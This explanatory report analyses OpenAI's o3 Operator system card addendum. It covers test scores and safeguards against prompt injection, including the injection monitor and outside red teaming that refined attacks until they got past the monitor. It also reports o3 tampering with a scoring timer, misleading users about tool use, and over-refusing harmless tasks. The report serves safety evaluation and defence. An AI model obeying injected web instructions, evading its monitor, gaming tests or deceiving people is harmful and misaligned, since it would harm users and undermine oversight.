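# OpenAI's o3 Operator system card addendum (May 2025)

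## What OpenAI replaced, and what the addendum covers

Operator was OpenAI's AI agent that used a web browser much as a person would to carry out tasks for a user, such as ordering groceries or booking a table. On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind it, a descendant of GPT-4o, with a version of o3, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI (2025) described the safety testing of the new version, "o3 Operator", in a five-page addendum to the system card for o3 and its smaller companion o4-mini. A system card is a developer's public report on how it tested a model or product for safety and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's main claims are that o3 Operator does at least as well as the old model on the risks specific to the product, and that it stays below "High", the level of dangerous capability at which company policy requires extra safeguards.

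Much of the detail behind those claims is in the *Operator System Card* (2025), which OpenAI released with the product on 23 January (the "January card"). The addendum is hard to follow without it.

### How Operator worked

Operator carried out a user's typed request in a remote browser, which was controlled by a model OpenAI called Computer-Using Agent (CUA). The model needed no special connection to the sites it visited. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a research post from launch day, the model ran in a loop. It received a screenshot of the browser, reasoned in text about what to do next with its earlier screenshots and actions still available, and then clicked, scrolled or typed. It repeated these steps with a new screenshot each time until it judged that it had finished or that it needed the user.

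This design creates a safety risk because the user's request and the screen's contents reach the model through the same input, and strangers write most of what is on the screen. The model can therefore mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction it should follow.

OpenAI taught the model to read a screen and click accurately through supervised learning, in which a model imitates worked examples. Longer tasks also require reasoning, correcting errors and coping with unexpected page behavior. The model learned these skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that succeed. The training data included public datasets, web crawls and human trainers' demonstrations of how to solve tasks on a computer.

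Few people could use Operator, which began as a "research preview" for US subscribers to Pro, ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan. OpenAI extended access to Pro subscribers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and some other countries in February, and in the European Union and its neighbours in March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* reported that the agent still required the $200 subscription when the new model arrived. OpenAI kept the audience small partly on purpose. Its January card explained that a limited release would let the company watch real use closely and strengthen the safeguards before more people came in.

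### Three sources of harm

In the same document, OpenAI sorted the dangers by whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned", used loosely to mean a source of harm. The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a mistake, or a hostile website might try to turn the agent against its user, an attack known as prompt injection. The addendum keeps this division, and the table below gives the safeguards it lists against each danger, with examples from the January card.

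| Source of harm | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A user who asks for harm | Ordering a regulated chemical to a home address | Safety training inherited from o3; further training and tests on harmful agent tasks; automated and human review for deception and fraud; rate limits |
| A model that errs | Sending an email to the wrong person | Confirmation before finalising a transaction; refusal of the highest-risk tasks; Watch Mode |
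| A hostile website or email | An email that orders the agent to open a link and fill in a survey | Training to resist injections; the prompt injection monitor; confirmation; Watch Mode |

A confirmation is a question to the user ("Should I proceed?") before the agent does something that affects the outside world, such as placing an order or deleting messages. Watch Mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites, especially email, whenever the user goes idle or leaves the page. The prompt injection monitor is a second model that inspects the current screenshot and halts the run if it detects anything suspicious. Operator should decline the highest-risk tasks even for a well-meaning user. These include bank transfers and high-stakes decisions. *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, gives a decision on a job application as an example.

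The last two rows of the table overlap a good deal because a hostile page does harm only if the model is misled by it. OpenAI's research post therefore treats such attacks as a kind of model mistake, and a check that catches other mistakes will often catch a successful attack too. In the January card, OpenAI called these shared checks "speed bumps" for attackers.

During training, the model learns to refuse, ask for confirmation and ignore injected instructions, so a developer has to train and test these behaviours again in each new model. Watch Mode, the monitor and the rate limits sit outside the model, so OpenAI could leave them in place when it changed models.

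The addendum's list of defences is shorter than January's, omitting the blocklist of forbidden sites and "takeover mode", in which the user types passwords and card numbers directly into the remote browser. OpenAI writes that o3 Operator uses the same layered approach as before, so both presumably stayed.

### One purchase, layer by layer

A request for Operator to buy a pair of running shoes is harmless in itself. OpenAI used a similar example in the January card to explain its policy. The model should decline to buy a controlled chemical, and it should also decline to buy shares, because OpenAI prohibits that task altogether.

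When the model starts to search, the browser will not open sites on the blocklist, which OpenAI says covers many gambling sites, adult entertainment, and drug or gun retailers. Suppose one shop's page includes a line telling any AI agent to "verify" the customer's address on another site. The model should treat the line as page content and keep shopping. If it starts to comply, the monitor should detect the text in the screenshot, pause the run and ask the user whether to continue.

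Operator asks the user to take over at the login and payment pages. OpenAI states that the agent neither collects nor screenshots what the user enters during these steps. Operator then fills in the rest and asks for approval before clicking the final button. If it has picked the wrong size, the user can catch the error then.

If the model makes a simple mistake in an ordinary shop, such as choosing the wrong size, that last question is almost the only safeguard. The monitor wouldn't catch the mistake because it looks for suspicious content. Watch Mode would apply only if the task led to a sensitive site, such as the user's inbox to find a discount code. Rate limits and later review target fraud and abuse at scale. Preventing these mistakes therefore depends largely on how reliably the model asks for confirmation, which OpenAI measured in both documents.

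### What changed in May, and what did not

The main change was the base model. OpenAI trains o3 and related models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In the o3 card of 16 April, OpenAI (2025) argued that this can help safety as well as capability, because the model can think through the company's rules when it gets a doubtful request. OpenAI made o3 Operator by fine-tuning o3 (training it further for a narrower purpose) with additional safety data for computer use, including datasets that teach the model when to confirm and when to refuse.

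OpenAI calls the data "additional" in comparison with what other models in the o3 family received, not with what the old Operator received. The addendum later explains that OpenAI addressed product-specific risks with the same datasets and techniques it used for the previous model, and used the same training data to teach o3 Operator to refuse harmful agent tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* could give the impression that the data was new to Operator, because it mentions the extra data under a heading about "safer web automation".

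Where o3 Operator scores better than its predecessor, the stronger base model is probably a more likely cause than the safety data, but this is a guess. OpenAI reports no experiment that would separate the two, such as a test of o3 with the computer-use training but without the safety data, and it does not give the size of the datasets.

OpenAI kept the product safeguards in place and says the prompt injection monitor is the same as before. o3 Operator inherits o3's skill at writing code but has no "native" access to a coding environment or to a terminal, the text window through which programmers give a computer commands, so it cannot directly run the programs it writes. It still has a slower route through the browser, because some coding environments are web pages. In one of its January tests, OpenAI asked the old Operator to predict a protein's structure by following an online notebook,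 a page that runs code, and the model succeeded in two of ten tries. The old model misread long strings of characters and made errors in text editors that it could operate only by sight.

Since 11 March, OpenAI had offered the GPT-4o-based model to selected outside developers through its API, which let them build the model into their own software. That version stayed on GPT-4o, so the new results in the addendum do not describe what these developers were using.

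This gap is larger than a one-line notice suggests, because OpenAI had listed ways the API added risk. Developers can rewrite the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, which makes it easier to get the model to break its rules. They can run the model outside a browser, on a computer's whole operating system, where a successful prompt injection can do more damage. They can also automate spam or fraud in bulk. OpenAI carried over its checks for injections and sensitive sites and supplied a starter kit that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, but said careful oversight by developers was still essential.

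### A short document that leans on a longer one

The addendum has two parts. The first covers standard tests that OpenAI also applies to its chat models. These tests check whether the model produces forbidden content when a user asks for it plainly or uses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's training. The second part covers the three sources of harm one by one and ends with a paragraph on severe-harm capabilities.

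Most of the product tests are reruns. OpenAI gave the new model the same tests as the old one for harmful agent tasks, confirmations and prompt injections, and published the two scores together. It added a manual review of nine scenarios in which private data might leak, and a comparison of o3 Operator with o3 on biology tests. Readers have to consult the January system card to learn how the safeguards work and how many cases most of the tests contain.

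Reruns put both models through the same test, but they test for old failures. For example, OpenAI built the prompt injection test from situations that had fooled earlier versions of the GPT-4o-based model. A model with a different base may make different errors, and the usual way to find out is to have people attack it.

OpenAI red-teamed the original Operator model in January, having people attack it to find weaknesses. Staff first tested a version without safeguards, with instructions to intervene before it could do real harm. OpenAI then added initial safeguards and gave access to vetted outside testers, who lived in twenty countries and together spoke two dozen languages. They tried to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks and prompt injections, sometimes using mock websites, databases or emails so that an exploit would not hurt anyone. OpenAI acknowledged that this caution may have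 hidden the worst cases, but the testing exposed weaknesses that led to further safeguards. It also supplied the attacks that OpenAI used to test its monitor. When the model was added to the API in March, OpenAI did another round of red teaming for that setting.

The addendum reports no new external red teaming of o3 Operator, though OpenAI may have done some without reporting it. It also lacks the limitations section that the January card had, although the warnings in that section still apply to o3 Operator. In January, OpenAI warned that people would use Operator in ways the company had not foreseen, that attackers would invent new injections and jailbreaks, and that many of Operator's defences were themselves machine-learning models, whose robustness against attack is still an unsolved problem.

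### The Preparedness Framework

The "High" in OpenAI's second main claim comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for rating models on capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far worse than a mistaken purchase or a stolen password.

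OpenAI rewrote the policy between the two Operator reports. In January it graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, and it could deploy only those that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Operator scored Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, for autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Version 2, dated 15 April, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. Critical covers unprecedented kinds of threat and requires safeguards even during development. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the company had stopped distinguishing low from medium risk. OpenAI said those levels had played no operational part in the work.

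Version 2 also changed the areas that OpenAI tracks, which are now biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's power to speed up AI research. In a public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its tools. The o3 card was the first that OpenAI issued under version 2, and o3 Operator takes its ratings from that card. The policy allows this because a model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one rated below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have grown significantly.

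As a result, readers can't directly compare the January and May ratings. "Below High" covers what used to be Low and Medium, so a model could have moved from one to the other without any change in its published rating. Persuasion, the only area in which the old Operator scored above Low, is no longer rated.

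## Harmful requests: refusals, jailbreaks and the severe-harm rating

OpenAI had to handle harmful requests long before its models could operate a browser. The company first gave o3 Operator tests it already used for ChatGPT, then tested the model on harmful tasks that an agent could carry out itself.

### Plain requests for forbidden content

The simplest test is a set of typed requests for content that OpenAI forbids, such as threats, hate speech or instructions for self-harm. OpenAI ran it because people can hold a conversation with Operator, even though it was not intended as a chatbot. An automatic grader checks each answer against OpenAI's policy. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of answers that do not break the policy, whether they are refusals or harmless replies.

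OpenAI reported that o3 Operator scored 100% in nine of the thirteen categories, 98% on threatening harassment and on sexual exploitation, and 99% on sexual content involving minors. It did slightly worse in those last three than the old model, which OpenAI calls "4o Operator" and which scored 100% in all three. OpenAI's claim that the new model's results "match or exceed" the old one's is about the product-specific tests, so these scores don't contradict it.

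The gaps may also mean very little. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each category, but it mentioned in the o3 card that one category, extremist propaganda, had only 30. In a set that small, a single bad answer lowers the score by more than three percentage points.

o3 Operator scored 92% on "semi-restricted" personal data, oddly lower than o3's 100%. OpenAI explains in footnotes that it had redefined its personal-data categories since January and that its testing systems had changed too much to run a newly created test on the old model. This accounts for the empty cells in 4o Operator's column, including this one, but not for the eight-point gap between o3 Operator and o3. That gap could come from two bad answers in 25 prompts or twenty in 250.

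A weakness here would matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, since an agent can look people up. The weakness does not seem to have lasted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July for Operator's successor, reports a score of 99.6% in what appears to be the same category.

By then OpenAI considered the whole test set "relatively saturated", meaning that recent models scored so close to perfect that the results no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI replaced it with a set of longer conversations, modelled on real use, in which the user makes several requests. On threatening harassment, o3 scored 99% on the old set and 67% on the new one. On non-violent illicit activity, it scored 100% and 74%. Lower scores were expected because OpenAI deliberately made the new set harder, but they show that a model with near-perfect scores can still fail often on harder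 tests. OpenAI gave no o3 Operator scores on the new set.

In January, OpenAI reported that the old Operator scored 92% overall on a harder, "challenging" test, but only 70% on sexual exploitation. o3 also scored 92% overall on this test in April. OpenAI did not report the test for o3 Operator, although it would have been more informative than the one it did report.

### Jailbreaks and a doubtful 0.37

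OpenAI used a benchmark called StrongREJECT to test o3 Operator against known jailbreaks, which are prompts people use to get around a model's refusals. The addendum reports scores of 0.97 for o3 Operator and 0.37 for 4o Operator, though the 4o Operator score is probably wrong. If both scores were right, this would be the largest safety gain in the addendum.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because jailbreak developers often exaggerated how well their methods worked. A jailbreak that gets past a model's safety training also tends to make the model less capable, so the attacker may get a useless answer. Their grader therefore assesses quality as well as compliance. Under its instructions, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), it judges whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the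 response was, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

OpenAI uses the benchmark differently. According to its July description of the method, it inserts a known jailbreak into a request from its ordinary refusal tests and scores the answer with the same policy graders. The metric is again not_unsafe, the share of all answers that stay within policy.

In January, however, OpenAI scored StrongREJECT with a stricter metric, goodness@0.1, which measures how safe the model is against only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each forbidden request. If a model resists 27 of 30 jailbreaks on one request, its not_unsafe score is 0.90, but its goodness@0.1 is zero because the three most effective jailbreaks all succeeded.

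OpenAI had earlier reported goodness@0.1 scores of 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for plain GPT-4o. The May 2025 addendum also lists 0.37, but for 4o Operator and under the label not_unsafe.

Scores of 0.66 on the strict metric and 0.37 on the lenient one cannot both be right for the same model on the same test. The strict metric averages the model's safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks, and the lenient one averages it against all of them, so the lenient score must be at least as high. It could be lower only if OpenAI had changed the jailbreaks, the requests or the grading between the two measurements.

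Results for other models make a copying error more likely. In its system card for GPT-4.5, a chat model released in February, OpenAI (2025) again reported a goodness@0.1 score of 0.37 for GPT-4o, and 0.87 for o1, the reasoning model that preceded o3. Two months later, o1 scored 0.97 on not_unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from August, reports not_unsafe scores between 0.94 and 0.98 for GPT-4o, depending on the category. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o in the meantime, but 0.37 looks unusually low beside these scores.

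| Where OpenAI published it | Metric | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| January card (OpenAI) | goodness@0.1 | 4o Operator 0.66; GPT-4o 0.37 |
| GPT-4.5 card, February (OpenAI) | goodness@0.1 | GPT-4o 0.37; o1 0.87 |
| o3 card, April (OpenAI) | not_unsafe | o3 0.97; o1 0.97 |
| Addendum, May (OpenAI) | not_unsafe, as labelled | o3 Operator 0.97; o3 0.97; 4o Operator 0.37 |
| GPT-5 card, August (OpenAI) | not_unsafe | GPT-4o 0.94 to 0.98 |

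Someone most likely copied GPT-4o's January score into the column for 4o Operator and gave it the new metric's name. The footnote on personal data fits this explanation, because OpenAI was already having trouble running new tests on the old model and had a reason to reuse old results. This is an inference from the published documents, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's web page for the addendum had no correction in June 2026, and in July the web version of the January card still listed 0.66 and 0.37.

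The size of the improvement is therefore unknown. If the attacks and the grading stayed the same, the old model scored at least 0.66 and the gain was at most 0.31, about half of what the addendum implies. The gain could be only a few hundredths if 4o Operator did about as well as GPT-4o later did. OpenAI drew no conclusion from the comparison and wrote only that o3 Operator performs about as well as o3 without computer use, which o3 Operator's score of 0.97 supports.

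Even the 0.97 covers only jailbreaks already in circulation. Attacks developed against a particular model can succeed much more often. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI described a set of prompts that red teamers made while attacking o3-mini, a small reasoning model. o3-mini gave safe answers to 26% of them, GPT-4o to 50% and o1 to 63%. The addendum includes no set of prompts developed by attacking o3 Operator.

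OpenAI also left out three other jailbreak tests from January. They used jailbreaks OpenAI had found in ChatGPT traffic, publicly known jailbreaks applied to its standard requests, and jailbreaks written by human red teamers. The old Operator scored 100% on all three, so a rerun could have shown a decline but not an improvement.

### Harmful tasks and needless refusals

An agent can cause harm through its actions as well as its words, for example by ordering something illegal. OpenAI tests this with an internal set of scenarios in which the harmful request comes either at the start or partway through a conversation. The scenarios fall into three categories. "Illicit activities" covers violence and non-violent crime, "prohibited financial activities" covers transactions in regulated goods, and the third category covers requests to search for sensitive personal data.

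| Test | 4o Operator | o3 Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals: illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refusals: prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refusals: searching for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% |
| Overrefusals (lower is better) | 30% | 13% |

The last row, which measures overrefusal (refusing something the model should have done), is the most informative. An agent that refused every request would score 100% in the first three rows but be useless. Developers can usually improve one kind of score by making a model more or less cautious, but this worsens the other. o3 Operator improved on both, which suggests that it is better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones.

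OpenAI said in January that it had tuned the original Operator's refusals "to be especially cautious". On the ChatGPT test set, that model complied with only 55% of the harmless requests, against 90% for GPT-4o. The o3 system card reports 84% for o3, so much of the new Operator's better judgment may come from its base model. OpenAI did not repeat the ChatGPT overrefusal test for o3 Operator.

Tests of overrefusal usually consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants "How do I build a bomb?" translated into Spanish. Someone ordering groceries would rarely make such a request, so the 13% rate does not mean that Operator refused 13% of ordinary errands. OpenAI doesn't describe the harmless tasks in the agent test or say how many there were.

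The addendum also doesn't give the number of harmful scenarios, so the rise from 97% to 100% might mean one more refusal or a dozen. In January OpenAI warned that a perfect score in testing doesn't guarantee perfect performance in real use. The addendum has no test that uses a jailbreak to get the agent to carry out a harmful task. StrongREJECT measures what the model writes in response to jailbreaks, and the agent scenarios measure whether it refuses harmful tasks, apparently without jailbreaks.

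A later result also supports the claim of improvement. It covers high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers, that Operator should decline for any user. In January OpenAI tested these refusals on artificially generated cases, and 4o Operator declined 94% of the time. The addendum has no matching figure, but in July OpenAI published scores for high-stakes financial tasks: 92% for 4o Operator, 98% for o3 Operator and 89% for its successor, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI gave no overrefusal rate with these scores, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT agent misjudged more of the risky tasks or was simply more willing to act.

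### A severe-harm rating taken from o3

OpenAI carried over o3's rating of below High under its Preparedness Framework instead of assessing o3 Operator from scratch. It argued that this was justified because the new model had received "minimal additional training" and had no native access to a coding environment or terminal.

This reasoning is fairly convincing for cybersecurity. OpenAI had given o3 a computer with hacking tools, and o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking puzzles with twelve attempts at each. It could not complete either of two simulated network attacks unless testers supplied part of the solution as code. A version of the same model that works through a browser, without those tools, would probably do worse.

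o3 was already close to the High threshold in biology. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would count as High. It expected its models to reach that level soon. It had also found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal.

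OpenAI based that judgment on several tests. In one, it inserted serious errors into published laboratory procedures and asked what had gone wrong. Nineteen scientists with doctorates provided the human baseline. A version of o3 with web access and without the usual refusals scored 43%, just above the median scientist's 42% but below the experts' consensus score of 54%. OpenAI later removed more cases in which the model might have found the answers online, and o3's score fell below the median. On questions about practical laboratory know-how, o3 scored above the experts' 80th percentile (63%) but again below their consensus score (80%).

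For o3 Operator, OpenAI made one new check, in which it "validated" that the model "underperforms o3" on the biological tests. It concluded that the model remained below High, but published no scores and did not say which tests it ran or how large the difference was.

A lower score could mean that the model knows less about biology or reasons about it less well, perhaps because training it to use a browser weakened some of its other abilities. OpenAI's conclusion depends on this interpretation.

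A lower score could also mean that the model refused more often, because o3 Operator had extra training in refusals, and a refusal can lower a score even when the model knows the answer. When OpenAI asked o3 about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version intended for release refused every question on operational planning. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains to answer even unsafe requests, scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI makes such versions to see what a model could do if its refusals failed, but doesn't mention one for o3 Operator.

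The testers may instead have failed to draw out the model's full abilities. OpenAI cautions in the o3 card that its results are a lower bound, which better prompts, tools or further training could raise. In January, OpenAI tested whether Operator could acquire resources on its own. One of the smaller tasks was to load a packaged program and start a server. The model failed all ten times with the standard prompt but succeeded nine times out of ten with a more detailed one.

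The addendum doesn't show which of these explanations applies. OpenAI may well have ruled out the last two internally, but readers can't check that.

The January tests would have helped because OpenAI had adapted them to an agent that works by viewing a screen. One set covered "biorisk tooling", such as using online design software or ordering DNA from a supplier. The old Operator succeeded 1% of the time overall, but many of its failures had little to do with biology. In one task, it found the right page of a genetic database in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters of the sequence each time. In another, it reached the upload step of a DNA order in all ten attempts.

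The other set tested whether the model could independently earn money, rent computing power and run another AI model. It reached the last step of renting a processor in six out of ten attempts, but completed neither of the other two tasks. Misreading text was again one of the causes of failure.

An agent might have passed more of these tests by seeing the screen more accurately, without knowing any more biology. o3 Operator may have seen the screen more accurately, but OpenAI did not report results for either set of tests again.

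The o3 card also summarises outside assessments of o3. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks, in some cases by tampering with the timer that scored its code. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes misled users and developers in order to complete a task, and in one test said it would not use a tool and then used it. Neither organisation thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI reported no comparable assessment of o3 Operator.

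Eight weeks after the addendum, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. The new agent came from the same family as o3 and could also operate a browser by sight, but the decision doesn't show that the May rating was a mistake. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent crossed the threshold. It was acting as a precaution, because its models were already near the threshold and a series of small improvements could push one past it.

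ChatGPT agent was also more capable, since it could run code in a terminal and do long research projects across many sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested it for OpenAI, found that it did about as well as o3 on tasks where such research was little help, and better on tasks where it helped. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged one and a half. It also designed DNA fragments almost perfectly in a task that required writing code. o3 Operator could not run code directly, and it could search the web only by clicking through pages. OpenAI published nothing on how much web search added to what o3 could already do.

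## Mistakes and hostile websites: confirmations and prompt-injection defences

Operator could also harm a user whose request was harmless, either by making a mistake or by following instructions on a hostile web page. In May, OpenAI reported small improvements on both risks, of two percentage points on confirmations and three on prompt injection. Both could be due to chance, though later tests suggest that the improvement on prompt injection was real.

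### How often Operator made mistakes

In January OpenAI tested the original model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. In those cases, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and ordered the wrong item in a food delivery.

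A confirmation lets the user catch a mistake before it takes effect, but only if the model stops to ask and the user checks the details. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but didn't explain the calculation. The model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, which is close to that estimate, so OpenAI may have assumed that users catch every mistake they are asked to confirm.

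The addendum has no new version of the 100-task test. It reports how often o3 Operator asks before acting, but not how often it makes mistakes.

### Confirmations: 94% against 92%

OpenAI measured recall, the share of cases in which the agent asks the user before acting when it should. The January test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. When OpenAI reran it in May, o3 Operator scored 94%, compared with 92% for the old model.

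Across 607 tasks, the old model would have failed to ask for confirmation about 49 times and the new one about 36 times, a difference of two percentage points. These counts are approximate because OpenAI called the January figure "average recall" and may have averaged across categories of different sizes.

Treating the scores as independent simple proportions gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to +5 points, which is consistent with a slight decline as well as a clear improvement. Both models faced the same tasks, so a paired comparison, based on the tasks where only one model asked for confirmation, could give a narrower interval. OpenAI has not published the task-by-task results needed for this.

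The more useful result may be that o3 Operator asked for confirmation in every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI doesn't give the number of transactions or the old model's score on them, but the old model had already failed publicly to ask for confirmation. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator to compare egg prices, and it bought some eggs without asking. The delivery cost $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous cases in which the model should ask.

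The 100% score suggests that OpenAI fixed at least part of this problem. But Fowler hadn't asked for a purchase, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its test includes cases where the model misunderstands the task that badly.

Recall also doesn't count needless confirmation questions, just as refusal rates don't count overrefusals. People who see too many pointless questions tend to stop reading them. OpenAI doesn't report how often either model asked needlessly, so the extra two points of recall could come from better judgment or from asking more often.

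### Nine private-data scenarios

An agent that can read a user's email can also leak its contents, for example by typing personal details into a form. OpenAI expects confirmations to prevent most such leaks. It also reviewed nine scenarios by hand and found "a low level of residual risk", but it does not say how many scenarios o3 Operator passed.

Even nine passes out of nine would be weak evidence, because an agent that leaked data in 28% of such scenarios would still pass all nine about one time in twenty. The failure rate in everyday use would be lower if the scenarios were unusually difficult, but OpenAI doesn't describe them.

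In July OpenAI did publish a count for a similar manual test, in which ChatGPT agent passed all eight tasks. OpenAI had chosen tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data. By the same calculation, eight passes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

### Prompt injection: a difference of one scenario

OpenAI reported that o3 Operator was susceptible to 20% of the prompt injections in its 31-scenario test, compared with 23% for the old model. In January, OpenAI used the same test to measure a rate of 62% with no mitigations and 47% with only written instructions to the model. Most of the drop from 62% to 20% therefore came from OpenAI's work in January, before the change of model in May.

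In a set of 31 scenarios, three points is about one scenario. The old model's 23% corresponds to seven failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 40%, so the test can't reliably detect a three-point change.

The 20% doesn't match a whole number of the 31 scenarios (six would be 19% and seven would be 23%), and the addendum does not explain why. One scenario may have dropped out, since six out of 30 is exactly 20%. OpenAI may instead have run each scenario several times and averaged the results, which would also explain why January's 62% and 47% don't match whole numbers of scenarios. Repeated runs would make the score steadier, but it would still depend on the same few scenarios.

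The 20% and 23% figures describe the model alone, without the monitor or Watch Mode, on scenarios that OpenAI chose because earlier versions had failed them. They don't measure how often attacks would succeed against someone using the product. Some of the failures were also harmless. OpenAI reviewed the old model's results by hand and found only one truly concerning case, which the monitor caught and Watch Mode also covered. The addendum reports no such review for o3 Operator, so readers can't tell whether any of the new model's failures were serious.

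### The monitor

OpenAI calls the prompt injection monitor the "primary layer of defense", but the addendum gives no new measurements of it, so the evidence again comes from January.

OpenAI had tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. It caught 76 of them, a recall of 99%, and missed a borderline case that did not work on Operator. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90%. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, it raised 46 false alarms, or about one for every 300 screens.

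The monitor's precision would be much lower in everyday use, where injections are presumably rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each correct one. A user who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

The 99% recall may also be optimistic for new attacks. After one red-teaming session turned up new methods, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This shows that the company can respond quickly to attacks it knows about, but 79% may be a better guide to how the monitor handles methods OpenAI hasn't seen.

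If the model falls for 20% of injections and the monitor misses 1%, the share that gets past both isn't necessarily 0.2%. The two rates come from different sets of attacks, and multiplying them works only if the model and the monitor fail independently. An injection that looks like an ordinary part of a page might get past both. Attackers can also try many versions and keep the ones that work.

OpenAI published no measurements of Watch Mode in either document.

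### Later tests of both Operator models

In July OpenAI published further results for both Operator models alongside those of ChatGPT agent. Three of the tests used injection scenarios that OpenAI based on red teaming of the visual browser. One measured whether the model ignored irrelevant instructions on a page. The other two involved data exfiltration, in which an attacker tries to make the agent send out private information. This information was already in the conversation in the "in-context" test, while the agent would have had to fetch it in the "active" test.

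| Test (higher is better) | 4o Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisting in-context data exfiltration | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisting active data exfiltration | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Confirmation recall | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

o3 Operator did better than its predecessor on all four tests, which supports the direction of OpenAI's claim in May. The largest gain was on active exfiltration, where the failure rate fell from 42% to 25%. This is much better evidence of improvement than a difference of one scenario in 31.

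OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the addendum does not give the number of cases in any of them. By the same simple calculation as for confirmations, it would take about 60 cases per model to distinguish a 17-point gap from chance, about 190 for the seven-point gap on irrelevant instructions, and more than 500 for the five-point gap on in-context exfiltration.

The confirmation result adds little because the two Operator models' scores differ by only 1.3 points. OpenAI doesn't explain why both scores are slightly lower than in the earlier reports. It warns that ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were not real. If the same problem affected the Operator scores, it could easily account for the 1.3-point difference.

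ChatGPT agent resisted both kinds of exfiltration less well than o3 Operator, although it is newer and better at ignoring irrelevant instructions. Like the May figures, the injection scores measure the model without its other defences. ChatGPT agent failed a quarter of the active exfiltration tests, so it depends heavily on those defences.

### Tests by outside researchers

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, also attacked the GPT-4o-based version of Operator in early 2025, before OpenAI replaced that model. In *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he showed that text on a web page could lead the agent to leak private details, including a home address and phone number, from sites where the user had logged in.

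Operator usually asked for confirmation before it submitted a form or changed a setting. Rehberger found that it rarely asked before smaller steps, which were enough to leak data. This is a problem for OpenAI's view that confirmations prevent most private-data leaks, because a confirmation before the final action comes too late if the data has already leaked. He also once saw Operator change an account status without asking, but he could not reproduce this.

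The monitor stopped some of Rehberger's attempts. He waited a few days, refined the attack and often got through. Most of the warnings he saw were generic and didn't show which content was suspicious, so a user would have had little basis for deciding whether to continue. Rehberger reported the attacks to OpenAI, and the ones he had demonstrated stopped working about two weeks later. His work shows that determined attackers could get past the defences, but he did not calculate a success rate.

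In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) at Ohio State University measured success rates. They reached Operator through Microsoft's Azure API. This was almost certainly the old model, since the API version stayed on GPT-4o. They also gave it control of a whole computer, not just a browser.

Their 864 tests combined ordinary technical tasks, such as installing software using a forum post, with injected instructions to steal or delete files or disrupt the machine. Most tests began on the page containing the injection, so an agent couldn't pass by failing to find it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

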